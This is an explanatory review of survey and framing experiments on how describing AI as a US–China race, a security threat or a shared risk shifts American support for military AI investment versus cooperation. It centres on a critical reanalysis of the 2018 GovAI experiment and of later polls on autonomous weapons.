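# How Descriptions of the AI Threat Change Support for Racing or Cooperation: The Survey and Experimental Evidence

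## What framing experiments on AI measure

Politicians, company executives and researchers describe artificial intelligence (AI) to the public in different ways. Some describe a race between the United States and China, some a weapon that an enemy could use against their country, and some a danger that all countries share. A framing experiment is a survey that tests whether such descriptions change what people want their government to do. Each respondent reads a randomly assigned description, then answers the same questions as everyone else.

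The questions concern two kinds of policy. Racing covers policies intended to get or stay ahead of a rival country in AI, such as more military AI spending or lighter rules to speed development. Cooperation covers policies that bind or coordinate rival countries, such as common safety standards, joint projects or treaties.

### The quarrel over the word "race"

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treated the rhetoric of an AI race as a risk separate from that of an actual race. Their worries included corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. Two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), later argued in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the race frame "may create the very dynamic it claims to describe". They appeal to the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look like a threat to another. In their account, American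 leaders who believe they are in a race spend more on AI, Chinese leaders take the spending as a sign of hostile intent and raise their own, and Washington then treats the Chinese response as further proof of the race.

The philosophers Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that China does not so far appear set on racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), but they think it may feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) had argued in *Against racing to AGI* that a country that holds back makes its opponents substantially less likely to race.

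Others think the contest is real, whatever it is called. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), an essay from the Washington think tank CNAS, predicted many AI arms races at once because AI is software with both civilian and military uses. But CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) called the arms-race narrative a mistaken view of the risks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 made dominance in the race its primary goal. Some writers give safety as a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave room to slow down later and get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes the government would be willing to use its lead that way. Sarah Kreps, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that the danger lies largely in the long, ambiguous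 period before human-level AI arrives, and suggests that faster development could make relations between states more stable.

Much of the argument over describing AI as a race with China depends on whether the description changes what people will support. Surveys of the public can test that, though they can't settle what Beijing intends. Critics fear that talk of a race builds public support for racing, and the people who use it hope that it does. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", the China scholar Samm Sacks told the AI news outlet Transformer. Its article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* documents years of advertisements and testimony based on that belief.

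We cannot tell from the historical record whether warnings about China increase support for AI spending. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while defence contractors warned Congress about China. The warnings may have led to the larger request, or China's progress may have prompted both. CSET's *Mainframes*, a study of AI rhetoric from a Georgetown University research centre, treats framing as an indicator of public and elite opinion, which does not establish that framing changes opinion. Isolating the effect of wording requires an experiment that varies the wording and holds everything else constant.

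### One news item in three frames

An arms-race frame describes AI as a contest between countries that one side will win. A national-security frame describes AI as something an adversary could use to harm the country. A shared-risk frame describes AI, or the race to build it, as a danger to all countries. Speeches often combine the arms-race and national-security frames, though their claims are separate. A country years behind in AI could still use the AI it has to attack a power grid.

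Here is an invented news item that could carry any of the three.

> An American laboratory has built an AI system that breaks into computer networks without human help. Chinese laboratories expect to have a similar system within a year. Congress will hold hearings next month. A former White House adviser commented on the news yesterday.

Only the adviser's comment changes.

| Frame | The adviser's comment |
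|---|---|
| Arms race | "This is a race between two countries, and only one of them will win it." |
| National security | "China could use a system like this to shut down our hospitals and power grid." |
| Shared risk | "No country can control a system like this, and an accident would hurt them all." |

The event, the speaker, the hearings and the questions that follow are the same in every version, and each comment is fifteen words long. The fixed part mentions China because, if only the arms-race and national-security versions did, a researcher could not separate the effect of the frame from the effect of mentioning China. The adviser also makes no recommendation, because a comment that ended "so we must spend more" would give respondents an answer along with the description, and the survey would partly measure their willingness to take advice.

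A comparison group reads the item without any comment. Comparing the arms-race group with this one measures the effect of the fifteen added words. If the comparison group had read nothing, the difference would reflect the whole item, including the news that Chinese laboratories are a year behind. Some researchers compare two frames directly, and the gap between the arms-race and shared-risk groups can look impressive even when neither group's answers differ much from those of people who read the item without comment.

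### Random assignment and the treatment effect

Suppose that 1,000 people take part and a computer in effect tosses a coin for each. About 500 read the arms-race version and about 500 the bare item. Because the coin knows nothing about them, the two groups will be alike on average in age, party, fear of China and everything else, including traits that nobody thought to measure. All then say how far they agree that the United States should spend more on military AI, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The treatment effect is the difference between the two average answers:

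treatment effect = average of the group that read the frame − average of the comparison group

If the arms-race group averages 0.6 and the comparison group 0.4, the estimated effect is 0.2 points.

A framing experiment can vary as little as the name of a country. In a survey reported in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the research group GovAI asked Americans to compare the AI research of either the United States or China, chosen at random, with that of other industrialised countries. Of those asked about the United States, 46% rated its research above average or best in the world, compared with 52% of those asked about China. Only the country's name differed between the two questions, so it accounts for the six-point gap, apart from sampling noise.

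Random assignment differs from random sampling. It makes the two groups in an experiment comparable with each other, but it doesn't make them resemble the nation, let alone the officials who set policy. A sound experiment on an online panel can therefore still give the wrong answer for people unlike the panel's members.

### Two designs that look similar

Researchers sometimes ask people a question before and after showing them a message. The change in their answers may not reflect the message's effect alone, because some respondents stick to their first answer to seem consistent, others guess what the researcher hopes to find, and thinking about the question again may shift opinion even without a message. Researchers can account for this by randomly assigning some respondents to answer twice without reading the message. This makes the design a randomised experiment, often a more precise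 one than asking only after the message, since each person's first answer accounts for much of the variation in the second.

Comparing separate polls provides weaker evidence still. If one poll asks whether the government should slow AI down for safety, and another that mentions China finds less support for slowing it, the mention of China may explain the gap, but so may the date, the sample, the answer options, or the preceding questions. American polls that set AI safety against a lead over China differ in several of these ways at once. Such polls are good evidence of how people answer a particular question at a particular time, but only randomly assigning the frame isolates its effect.

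### How small an effect a survey can detect

Chance alone will make two group averages differ a little, so a survey can miss a real effect that is small. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real and of a given size. For two equal groups of *n* people, the smallest effect that meets this standard is approximately

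2.8 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations,

where a standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. The term √(2/*n*) is the typical chance error in the difference between two averages. To count as significant at the usual 5% level, an estimate must lie 1.96 of these errors away from zero. For the estimate to clear that bar four times in five, the true effect must sit another 0.84 errors beyond it, and 1.96 plus 0.84 makes 2.8.

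With 500 people per group, the formula gives a detectable effect of about 0.18 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question where opinion splits evenly, that is about 9 percentage points. If answers on the five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, the invented effect of 0.2 points equals 0.17 standard deviations, which is slightly too small, and an experiment of this size would detect it roughly three times in four. Halving the detectable effect takes four times as many people, and detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations takes nearly 1,600 per group.

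With 20 people per group, a plausible number when the respondents are busy officials, the smallest detectable effect is about 0.9 standard deviations, or some 44 percentage points on the evenly split question. A single paragraph hardly ever moves people that far, so a null result leaves nearly every realistic effect possible. With groups this small, an estimate must also be at least about 0.6 standard deviations to reach significance. If the true effect is 0.2, any significant estimate will therefore overstate it at least threefold.

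Testing whether a frame works better on one group than another requires an even larger sample. Suppose the 1,000 respondents are half Republicans and half Democrats, with each party divided evenly between the two versions. The smallest detectable difference between the effect on Republicans and the effect on Democrats is then about 0.35 standard deviations, twice the figure for the whole sample. When a study reports that a frame moved Republicans and not Democrats, it has often found two noisy estimates, only one of which happened to reach statistical significance.

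### What respondents have already heard

A framing experiment measures the effect of reading a message one more time. It misses any effect the message had on respondents who met it before the survey, and a larger sample does not fix this. Researchers call this earlier contact prior exposure. Suppose the arms-race comment raises support for military AI spending by 10 points among people new to the idea and has no effect on people who already know it. If 70% of respondents know it, the experiment will show an effect of 3 points. The idea may have changed the views of that 70% years ago, but they make up the same share of both groups, so the earlier change cancels out.

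Prior exposure to these frames seriously complicates experiments on Americans. Transformer dates their fear of losing an AI race to China from 2017. In January 2025 the chief executive of Scale AI, an AI company with Pentagon contracts, took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the new president that America must win "the AI War". The same year an advocacy group with funding from Meta ran television and Facebook advertisements on the theme, and by September 2026 Donald Trump was declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The shared-risk frame has circulated too, notably since 2023, when many leading AI researchers signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A null result today is therefore weaker evidence that race talk is harmless than it would have been in 2017. Asking respondents what they have heard helps only a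 little, because people who follow AI news also differ from other people in many other ways.

Experiments can also overstate a message's lasting effect, because respondents usually answer within minutes of reading it and nobody in the survey argues back. Some of the effect may be gone within days. To tell a change of mind from a passing reaction, researchers need to question the same people again a week or a month later, without showing them the message a second time. Effects don't necessarily fade. GovAI proposed newspaper op-eds as a stronger message for future experiments, citing 2018 work by Coppock and colleagues on their long-lasting effects. But an experiment that uses a single reading doesn't measure the effect of nine years of speeches and advertisements, which is the kind of exposure that critics of race talk have in mind.

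### Why racing and cooperation need separate questions

Many people support both racing and cooperation on AI, so a description of the threat that raises support for one need not lower support for the other. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*, rejected the arms-race framing and wanted dialogue with China on AI safety, but they also thought it worth spending money to outpace rivals in military AI. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to race first and then use its lead to set up an international safety regime. Ordinary respondents also combine the two. In the 2018 American experiment on a US–China arms race, GovAI found a correlation of only −0.05 between agreement with more military AI investment and agreement with cooperation, where −1 would mean perfect opposites and 0 no relation.

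A trade-off question, which makes respondents choose between two goods such as AI safety and a lead over China, would force Pascal and Hwang to pick a side. It shows which good people would give up if they had to, but not how a frame changed their answers. If more people choose cooperation over racing after reading the shared-risk comment, they may have come to support cooperation more, or they may only support military spending less and think no better of a treaty than before. A negotiator who needs public backing for an agreement with China would want to know which happened, and she could find out only from separate questions about cooperation and military spending.

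## The 2018 American experiment on a US–China AI arms race

In June 2018 Zhang and Dafoe, two researchers at the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford University, asked Americans separate questions about racing and about cooperation with China. Each respondent had just read one of four versions of a news item. The survey company YouGov interviewed 2,387 people, selected 2,000 who resembled the adult population in gender, age, race and education, and weighted their answers to improve the match. *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe 2019) reports the answers of these 2,000 adults. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to search the data for a chance result. According to GovAI's *Appendix A*, the data and code are public.

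### What each group read

All participants first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. The comparison group of 510 people read nothing more, while the rest also read one of three continuations.

The nationalist message was shown to 505 people. It said that some American military and technology leaders wanted the government to spend much more on AI research to stay ahead of China, and to develop military AI with American companies. It then described a leaked memo in which a senior National Security Council official compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, and warned that China was on a path to "getting there first".

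Another 493 people read that some prominent thinkers feared an arms race in which the two countries might rush to deploy military AI that they neither understood nor controlled. Those thinkers feared that the rush could cause a catastrophic accident, such as a rapid, automated escalation involving nuclear weapons. Participants also read that Elon Musk, described as the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, had called national competition for AI superiority the "most likely cause of World War Three".

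The remaining 492 people read the same paragraph about catastrophic accidents, but with a different quotation, this one from the physicist Stephen Hawking. He warned that AI could be "the worst event in the history of our civilization" but said that, with proper management, researchers could "create AI for the good of the world". Zhang and Dafoe called this version the common-humanity message.

The Musk and Hawking messages both use a shared-risk frame. The nationalist message uses an arms-race frame and also recommends a policy. None of the messages uses a pure national-security frame, because none describes what China might do to Americans with its AI.

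All four groups then said how much they agreed with two statements, shown in random order. One was that the United States "should invest more in AI military capabilities" so that it "doesn't fall behind China's", "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race", with examples such as more research money for the military and universities. The other was that the country "should work hard to cooperate with China" to avoid the "dangers" of an arms race, "even if" it meant sacrificing some American advantages. Its examples were joint work between American and Chinese laboratories and common safety standards.

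### How far the answers moved

The table gives each group's average agreement on a scale from −2 to +2. The averages come from the answer counts in the appendix. The 12% to 16% of people who said "don't know" were assigned the overall average, as in Zhang and Dafoe's own analysis.

| Message read after the prompt | People | More military AI investment | Cooperation with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 510 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
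| Nationalist | 505 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Musk | 493 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Hawking | 492 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Only the Musk message had a clear effect, lowering average support for military investment by 0.17 points. It may also have raised support for cooperation slightly, but the 0.05-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Zhang and Dafoe describe the drop in support for investment as 27%, which a reader could easily mistake for 27 percentage points. The share of people who agreed with more military investment fell by only three points, from 49% to 46%. The 27% is a relative fall in the average answer, which the appendix tables show dropping by 0.17 from the comparison group's 0.61. That percentage depends on where zero is on the scale. If the researchers had numbered the same five answers from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.61 to 3.45, or about 5%.

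The change is clearer in how strongly people felt. The share who strongly agreed with military investment fell from 23% to 18%, and the share who disagreed, strongly or not, rose from 14% to 20%. Zhang and Dafoe write in their summary that support "slightly" decreased, which describes the result better than their percentage does.

The uncertainty appears only as error bars on a chart, but the group sizes and answers imply a standard error (the typical chance error) of about 0.07 points for each effect. The true effect of the Musk message on investment could therefore plausibly be a fall of anywhere from 0.03 to 0.30 points, and the survey weights would widen that range somewhat. The estimate is about 0.15 standard deviations, a little below what groups of 500 can reliably detect.

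The experiment compared three messages with the control group on two statements, making six comparisons. Even if no message had any effect, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be up to about one in four. Elsewhere in the survey, when comparing 13 AI problems, the researchers guarded against this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests (Center for the Governance of AI, *Appendix C*). For six comparisons, the same rule would require a *p*-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the message did nothing) below 0.008. The Musk result has a *p*-value of roughly 0.015, so it is suggestive evidence that needed a second experiment to confirm it.

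### Support for both policies at once

Across the four groups, 48% agreed with more military investment and 49% with cooperation. The two answers were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05), so respondents did not divide into hawks who wanted to race and doves who wanted to cooperate.

GovAI also reported that 29% of those who favoured cooperation favoured military investment too. This is hard to reconcile with the other results. The two answers were almost uncorrelated, so supporters of cooperation should have favoured investment about as often as everyone else, which was nearly half the time. The figure fits better as the share of the whole sample that agreed with both statements, though the researchers don't describe it that way. That reading would mean that more than one respondent in four endorsed both policies, rather than about one in seven.

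Some of this overlap may come from the question format. People who tend to agree with any survey statement will agree with both, which they could not have done if asked to choose between the two policies. Others may have wanted both policies for their own sake, as Pascal and Hwang did. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise built up nuclear weapons while they negotiated arms control.

Zhang and Dafoe thought that the Musk message made people more likely to see the two policies as incompatible. The correlation between support for the two was −0.12 in that group, compared with −0.06 in the comparison group, −0.03 among readers of the nationalist message and −0.01 among readers of the Hawking message. With about 500 people in each group, chance alone easily produces a gap of 0.06 between two correlations. They also found that readers of the Musk message agreed significantly more with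 cooperation than with investment, whereas the other groups rated the two about equally. That difference mostly reflects the fall in support for investment among readers of the Musk message.

### A comparison group that had already read about a race

The prompt told all 2,000 people that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment lacked a comparison group that read nothing about a race. It therefore cannot show whether those words raised or lowered support for military AI. Comparisons with the nationalist group can show only the effect of adding advice and a leaked memo to the arms-race frame that everyone read.

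The comparison group's 49% support for military investment is not a neutral baseline, because people in that group had just read that China was spending billions on autonomous weapons.

Many respondents had probably met the subject even earlier in the survey. The printed questionnaire places two other sets of questions before the experiment. In one, 766 of the 2,000 respondents judged how likely and how important a US–China arms race was, as one of a list of AI problems. In the other, everyone answered the question described earlier about the standing of American or Chinese AI research. If the survey followed the printed order, all respondents had thought about national standing in AI before they reached the experiment.

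The prompt complicates the Musk result less, because his warning pointed in the opposite direction, but the prompt still limits whom the result describes. A warning that competition will cause a world war is presumably more persuasive to someone who has just read that the competition has begun, and it might have little effect on a reader who doubts that there is a race.

### The same danger with two quotations

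In their summary, Zhang and Dafoe attribute lower support for military AI to information about the risks of an arms race. But the Hawking group read the same paragraph about those risks, and its average on military investment was 0.60, almost the same as the comparison group's 0.61. If the paragraph, which described accidents and nuclear escalation, had caused the drop, support should have fallen in both groups that read it.

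The Musk and Hawking groups differ by 0.16 points, a little over twice the standard error, so the closing quotations may well have mattered. They may also have had no effect, with chance lowering one group's average and raising the other's. Pooling the two groups gives the best estimate of the shared paragraph's effect. Support for military investment in the pooled groups was 0.09 points lower than in the comparison group, about one and a half standard errors, which is too small a difference to establish an effect.

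Even if the quotations did matter, the experiment can't tell us why, because the speaker and the message changed together. Respondents may have trusted Musk, a businessman, more or less than Hawking, a scientist, on military questions. They may also have reacted to the different arguments. Musk blamed competition between nations, so more military spending could look like a step towards the war he predicted. Hawking blamed badly managed AI and hoped that good management would prevent the harm, which a reader could take as a reason for America to invest more and manage AI itself.

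A researcher could separate these explanations by having each speaker deliver each argument, which would take four groups instead of this experiment's two. An unnamed expert would be a useful third speaker. The choice of name can matter a good deal. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), a consultancy's test of ways to talk about AI risk, found that warnings from Musk and two other heads of AI companies were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. That test didn't separate the speakers from the warnings either, but it is a reason not to assume that a Musk quotation from 2018 would work the same way on today's public, which also knows him as the head of an AI company.

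### The costs inside the statements

Each statement included a drawback of the policy. Agreeing meant supporting military investment "even if" it might make the arms race worse, or cooperation "even if" America gave up some of its advantages. With this wording, Zhang and Dafoe avoided a common weakness of polls, in which people approve of a policy because nobody has mentioned its drawbacks.

However, this wording exposed the comparison group to some of the messages it was supposed to go without. People who had read no warning about arms races still read in one statement that military investment might worsen the race, and in the other that such a race had "dangers". Likewise, people who had not seen the nationalist message read that America could lose its advantages by cooperating. Anything everyone learned from the statements would make the groups more alike and the measured effects smaller.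 Half the sample also read the cooperation statement first, so they read about the dangers of an arms race just before they answered on military investment.

It is also unclear why people disagreed with the investment statement. They might have opposed military AI, or supported it but not if it would worsen an arms race. The Musk message could have lowered support solely by making an arms race seem more dangerous. In that case, it might not have changed answers to a question that asked only whether to spend more on military AI.

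Zhang and Dafoe concluded in the heading of this part of their report that communicating the dangers of an arms race "requires explaining policy trade-offs". They suggested that later studies use videos, among other things, to explain that investing in military AI makes cooperation with China less likely. No group in their experiment read such an explanation, so their conclusion is a reasonable guess about what might work better, which a later experiment would have to test.

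### Why the nationalist message raised no support for investment

The group that read the nationalist message supported military investment slightly less than the comparison group did, by 0.08 points, even though the message recommended nearly the same proposals as the investment statement that followed. It called for more spending on AI and partnerships with technology companies for military use.

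The sample size explains little of this. With a standard error of about 0.07, the plausible effects on support for racing run from a fall of 0.21 points to a rise of 0.06. That rise would be only about a twentieth of a standard deviation, so the result is fairly strong evidence that this nationalist message, added to this prompt, did not build much support for racing. The evidence about cooperation is weaker. The message lowered average support for cooperation by 0.09 points, and a fall of as much as 0.23 remains plausible, so Zhang and Dafoe's summary that the message "failed to affect" people's preferences is too strong on that point.

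Inattention is also a poor explanation. Some people certainly hurried through the survey, but careless reading would have weakened the effect of the Musk message as well.

The prompt is a more plausible explanation. Participants had just read that China was spending billions in an arms race, so they may have already reached the nationalist message's conclusion. Having seen the same argument in the news would have a similar effect. Only about half of the comparison group favoured investment, so support had plenty of room to grow, but the people still unpersuaded may have been the hardest to persuade.

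Alternatively, the message may have made some readers want to spend more and others want to stop, leaving the average about the same. It described China's programme in terms associated with the atomic bomb, and a comparison with nuclear weapons can make people fear the race itself as well as losing it.

Party loyalty could have split readers in a similar way. The memo came from an official of the National Security Council in June 2018, when Donald Trump was president, so its advice may have become more appealing to Republicans and less appealing to Democrats. *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States* cites earlier research which found that cues from the opposing party polarise views on foreign policy, but it also gives reasons to expect less polarisation now that both parties see China as a threat. The 2018 sample had more Democrats (699) than Republicans (470), so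 opposite reactions of equal strength would produce a slight fall overall, like the one Zhang and Dafoe found. This is speculation until someone compares the parties. The public data would allow that comparison, but each message reached only about 118 Republicans and 175 Democrats, too few to detect anything but large effects.

The simplest explanation is that an anonymous official's advice to spend more on AI does not persuade many people. Another is that the prompt had already persuaded the respondents, and the experiment cannot show which is right. The difference matters to anyone worried about race talk, which is harmless under the first explanation but has already persuaded people under the second.

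### How likely respondents thought cooperation was

People may reject cooperation with China because they think it is undesirable or because they think it is hopeless. To measure the second belief, Zhang and Dafoe asked each respondent how likely it was that the two countries could cooperate on each of three issues, drawn at random from five.

| Issue | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Making AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values | 48% |
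| Preventing AI cyberattacks | 45% |
| Banning the use of lethal autonomous weapons | 43% |
| Supporting people who lose their jobs to automation | 40% |
| Preventing AI surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties | 40% |

Lethal autonomous weapons select and fire on targets without a human decision at the time. Zhang and Dafoe were not surprised that surveillance ranked last, given how differently the two governments treat human rights. They took the results as a sign that Americans see some potential for cooperation on every issue.

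The averages overstate the public's optimism. On each issue, the most common answer was that success and failure were about equally likely, which is a natural choice for someone who has never considered the question. Another 13% to 16% said they didn't know. Most of those who took a side were pessimistic. Even on AI safety, where respondents were most optimistic, 28% thought cooperation more likely than not and 32% thought it less likely. On surveillance, the figures were 18% and 45%.

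Respondents were estimating how likely cooperation is, so their answers shouldn't be read as support for any agreement. A person can strongly support a ban on autonomous weapons and give it a 10% chance. The questions also come straight after the experiment in the printed questionnaire, so respondents had probably just read about an arms race, and three-quarters of them had also read one of the messages. The published tables combine all four groups, so they don't show whether the Musk or nationalist message changed how likely cooperation seemed, though anyone could also check this with the public data.

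### The experiment as history

Zhang and Dafoe surveyed Americans more than four years before the release of ChatGPT, when few had knowingly used an AI system that could hold a conversation, so the levels of support they found describe the public at that time. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, warn that survey results on AI depend heavily on the timing and framing of the questions, and found a lack of high-quality studies that track opinion over time. Party may also matter more now than it did then. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important for the United States to be the leader in AI.

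The experiment's effects might have changed less since 2018 than the levels of support it measured, but there seems to be no direct replication or published reanalysis from 2025 or 2026 to settle the question. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe's conference paper on the same survey, focused on the problems people wanted managed and the institutions they trusted.

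Recent studies have asked related questions, but not the same one. *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, a 2025 conference poster by Yujin Zhang and Zu, describes a pilot with 199 Americans. (Baobao Zhang, who ran the 2018 experiment, is a different researcher.) The pilot randomly varied who owned a new technology, AI or electric vehicles, and measured whether participants thought the government should encourage or restrict its use. Foreign ownership lowered support by 0.58 points (standard error 0.22), which is about half a standard deviation and more than three times the effect of the Musk message. But refusing to use a rival's technology differs from paying to outpace it, and estimates from such small samples tend to shrink when researchers repeat the studies.

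Fear of AI may not always reduce support for military AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a much larger survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, found that people who saw more risk in AI supported its military use more, contrary to the researchers' prediction. This is a correlation, so it does not contradict the Musk result, which came from randomly assigning people to read the warning. The two findings could both be true if the effect of fear depends on which danger people have in mind. Musk described a war that both countries would bring about by competing, which is a reason to hold back. Someone who thinks of AI as dangerous in an enemy's hands may want it for their own army for that reason.

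## Support for AI weapons when other countries build them

Many Americans who oppose AI weapons change their answer when asked to imagine another country building them. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 39% supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons for conflicts with other countries, and 48% opposed it. When asked to suppose that other nations developed such weapons first, 53% supported developing them and 32% opposed it. Gallup, a polling company, ran the survey of 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit concerned with American competitiveness in technology.

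Opposition to AI weapons fell by 16 points and support rose by 14 on the condition that other countries build them, while the share with no opinion grew from 13% to 15%. Strong support rose by 13 points to 25%, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*. Vigers and Lall conclude that support is conditional on other nations going first, but this overstates the result. Some 39% supported the weapons without the condition and 32% opposed them even with it, so the condition may have changed the answer of only about one American in seven.

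The Axios headline names China, but the condition that Gallup reports mentions only other nations. A respondent could have pictured Russia, Iran or France.

### What a conditional question measures

Gallup's figures would be experimental evidence if it had randomly chosen which respondents heard the condition about other countries, but Vigers and Lall mention no random assignment. They write that opinion shifts when Americans "are asked to consider" the other countries, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the same people answered both questions. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because the standard error would have been under two points even if each half of the sample had heard a different version. However, something besides the thought of a foreign weapon might also have moved the answers.

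In an older poll, from August 2018, the Washington think tank Brookings surveyed 2,000 adult internet users. Question 9 was whether AI technologies should be developed for warfare, and question 10 repeated it with the added words "if we know adversaries already are developing them".

| Poll | Condition | Support | Oppose | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings 2018 | None | 30% | 39% | 32% |
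| Brookings 2018 | Adversaries already developing | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| Gallup–SCSP 2025 | None | 39% | 48% | 13% |
| Gallup–SCSP 2025 | Other nations develop first | 53% | 32% | 15% |

Support rose by 15 points in the Brookings poll and 14 in the Gallup poll. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, because Brookings asked about AI for warfare in general, which includes logistics and intelligence, while Gallup asked about autonomous weapons.

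When people are asked a question twice, their first answer can influence their second. Brookings did not ask a separate group only the conditional question, so its survey cannot measure the size of any such influence.

A conditional question also differs from a frame because people answering it say what their country should do if others act, a rule they may have held for years, while people shown a frame are told that others have acted. In Gallup's survey, 87% thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. Many who opposed American weapons in the first question presumably already assumed that foreign militaries were working on AI. A speech telling them so might not change their minds, even if they would answer yes to the conditional question.

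Support for "developing" AI weapons also doesn't necessarily mean support for deploying them. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, reports a Morning Consult poll of 1,976 adults conducted in February 2026. Only 21% supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, while 49% would research them without deploying them and 13% opposed even the research. Yet 71% agreed that the country should research and develop such weapons to understand the technology and defend against enemies who might use them, even if it chose not to deploy them.

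Mentioning enemies may not explain any of the rise from 21% to 71%, because 70% had already accepted at least research in the question that mentioned no enemy. Some of Gallup's 53% may likewise have wanted the weapons researched but not used in combat.

### News that others are building the weapons

Before either poll, the political scientist Michael Horowitz had tested the effect of context with random assignment, as he describes in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016). He compared people who answered without any context with people who first read about circumstances that made the weapons seem more necessary. Some read that the weapons would protect American troops, some that they were more effective than the alternatives, and others that they were no more effective. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary.

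The Colgate Maroon-News, a student newspaper, reported on a later lecture by Horowitz in *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*. He said that people also became more supportive of the weapons when they learned that other nations were developing them, and that their moral qualms then went away. The two polls suggest that this goes too far, since a quarter of Brookings' respondents and nearly a third of Gallup's remained opposed even if other countries were developing the weapons.

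Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey had found that most Americans opposed autonomous weapons, objected to Horowitz's experiment in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. The dispute matters legally because the Martens clause, a provision in the laws of war, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience", and campaigners for a ban cite public opposition as evidence that the weapons violate it. For example, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) publicised an Ipsos survey, commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in which 62% of respondents across 28 countries opposed using them. Horowitz thought it was too early to conclude that the weapons violate the clause, because opposition that depends on context could fall as the context changed.

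Carpenter replied that Horowitz's experiment tested only arguments in favour of the weapons. No version described the robots malfunctioning or killing civilians, although respondents to her earlier survey had raised such fears unprompted. She preferred to rely on his comparison group, in which 48% opposed the weapons and 38% supported them. Gallup found almost exactly the same split nine years later. Horowitz answered that he had started from her evidence of opposition and wanted to see how firm that opposition was. He expected unfavourable information to increase it and agreed that somebody should test this.

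Carpenter's objection is sound if the aim is to learn what people think of the weapons themselves. But asking whether people would support the weapons if other countries built them is probably a better way to predict support for racing, because that condition already holds. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a later American experiment, lists China, Russia, Israel and South Korea among the countries investing in autonomous military technology, and a public debate about American weapons would be unlikely to leave them out.

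Horowitz used a convenience sample and thought that survey respondents probably knew little about autonomous weapons. DiGiuseppe and colleagues returned to the question in a 2025 preprint, *AI on the Battlefield?*, with 2,500 Americans who had had more time to become familiar with AI. As experimental treatments, the researchers provided information that rivals, or allies, were already developing lethal autonomous weapons. They measured support for developing the weapons and for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield.

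News that others were building the weapons raised support for building them, but competition from other countries left support for cooperation unchanged. The first result is better evidence than either poll that foreign weapons programmes affect opinion. It confirms the direction of the shift in the polls but not its size of 14 or 15 points, because reading that others are building a weapon is different from saying what to do if they were.

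The preprint also reports correlations. People were more likely to support the use of lethal AI weapons if they supported AI in general, held favourable views of militarism and American hegemony, or perceived more competition from other countries. The correlation with perceived competition adds little to the similar experimental result, because it doesn't show that competition changed anyone's mind. Someone who has always wanted a stronger military may both notice foreign competition more and want more weapons.

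DiGiuseppe and colleagues conclude that security concerns can override opposition to taboo weapons. This explanation fits the effect of news about allies less well than the effect of news about rivals, because Americans have little reason to fear a British or Japanese autonomous weapon. Respondents may instead feel that a weapon friendly democracies are building can't be so immoral, or that refusing to build it achieves nothing once it exists. They may simply dislike the idea of the United States coming second. They may also infer that the allies have seen a threat, which would be consistent with the security explanation.

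If news that allies are building AI weapons raises support nearly as much as news that rivals are, then part of what looks like fear of China in responses to the arms-race frame is a reaction to the weapons' spread. A speech could produce that reaction without mentioning an enemy. An experiment could separate the two reactions by telling another group that America's allies had considered the weapons and refused to build them. If support fell in that group, the allies' example would matter apart from any fear of a rival.

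The lack of a detected effect on cooperation makes a large drop in support for limits unlikely, though a fall of three or four percentage points could easily have been missed. If the researchers divided 2,500 people evenly among a comparison group and two message groups, each group would have about 830 people, enough to detect an effect of roughly 0.14 standard deviations, or 7 points on an evenly divided question. This null result is evidence against the fear that every gain in support for racing reduces support for cooperation. The 2018 American experiment supports the same conclusion, because answers on the two policies were almost unrelated.

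### Fear of AI and support for military AI

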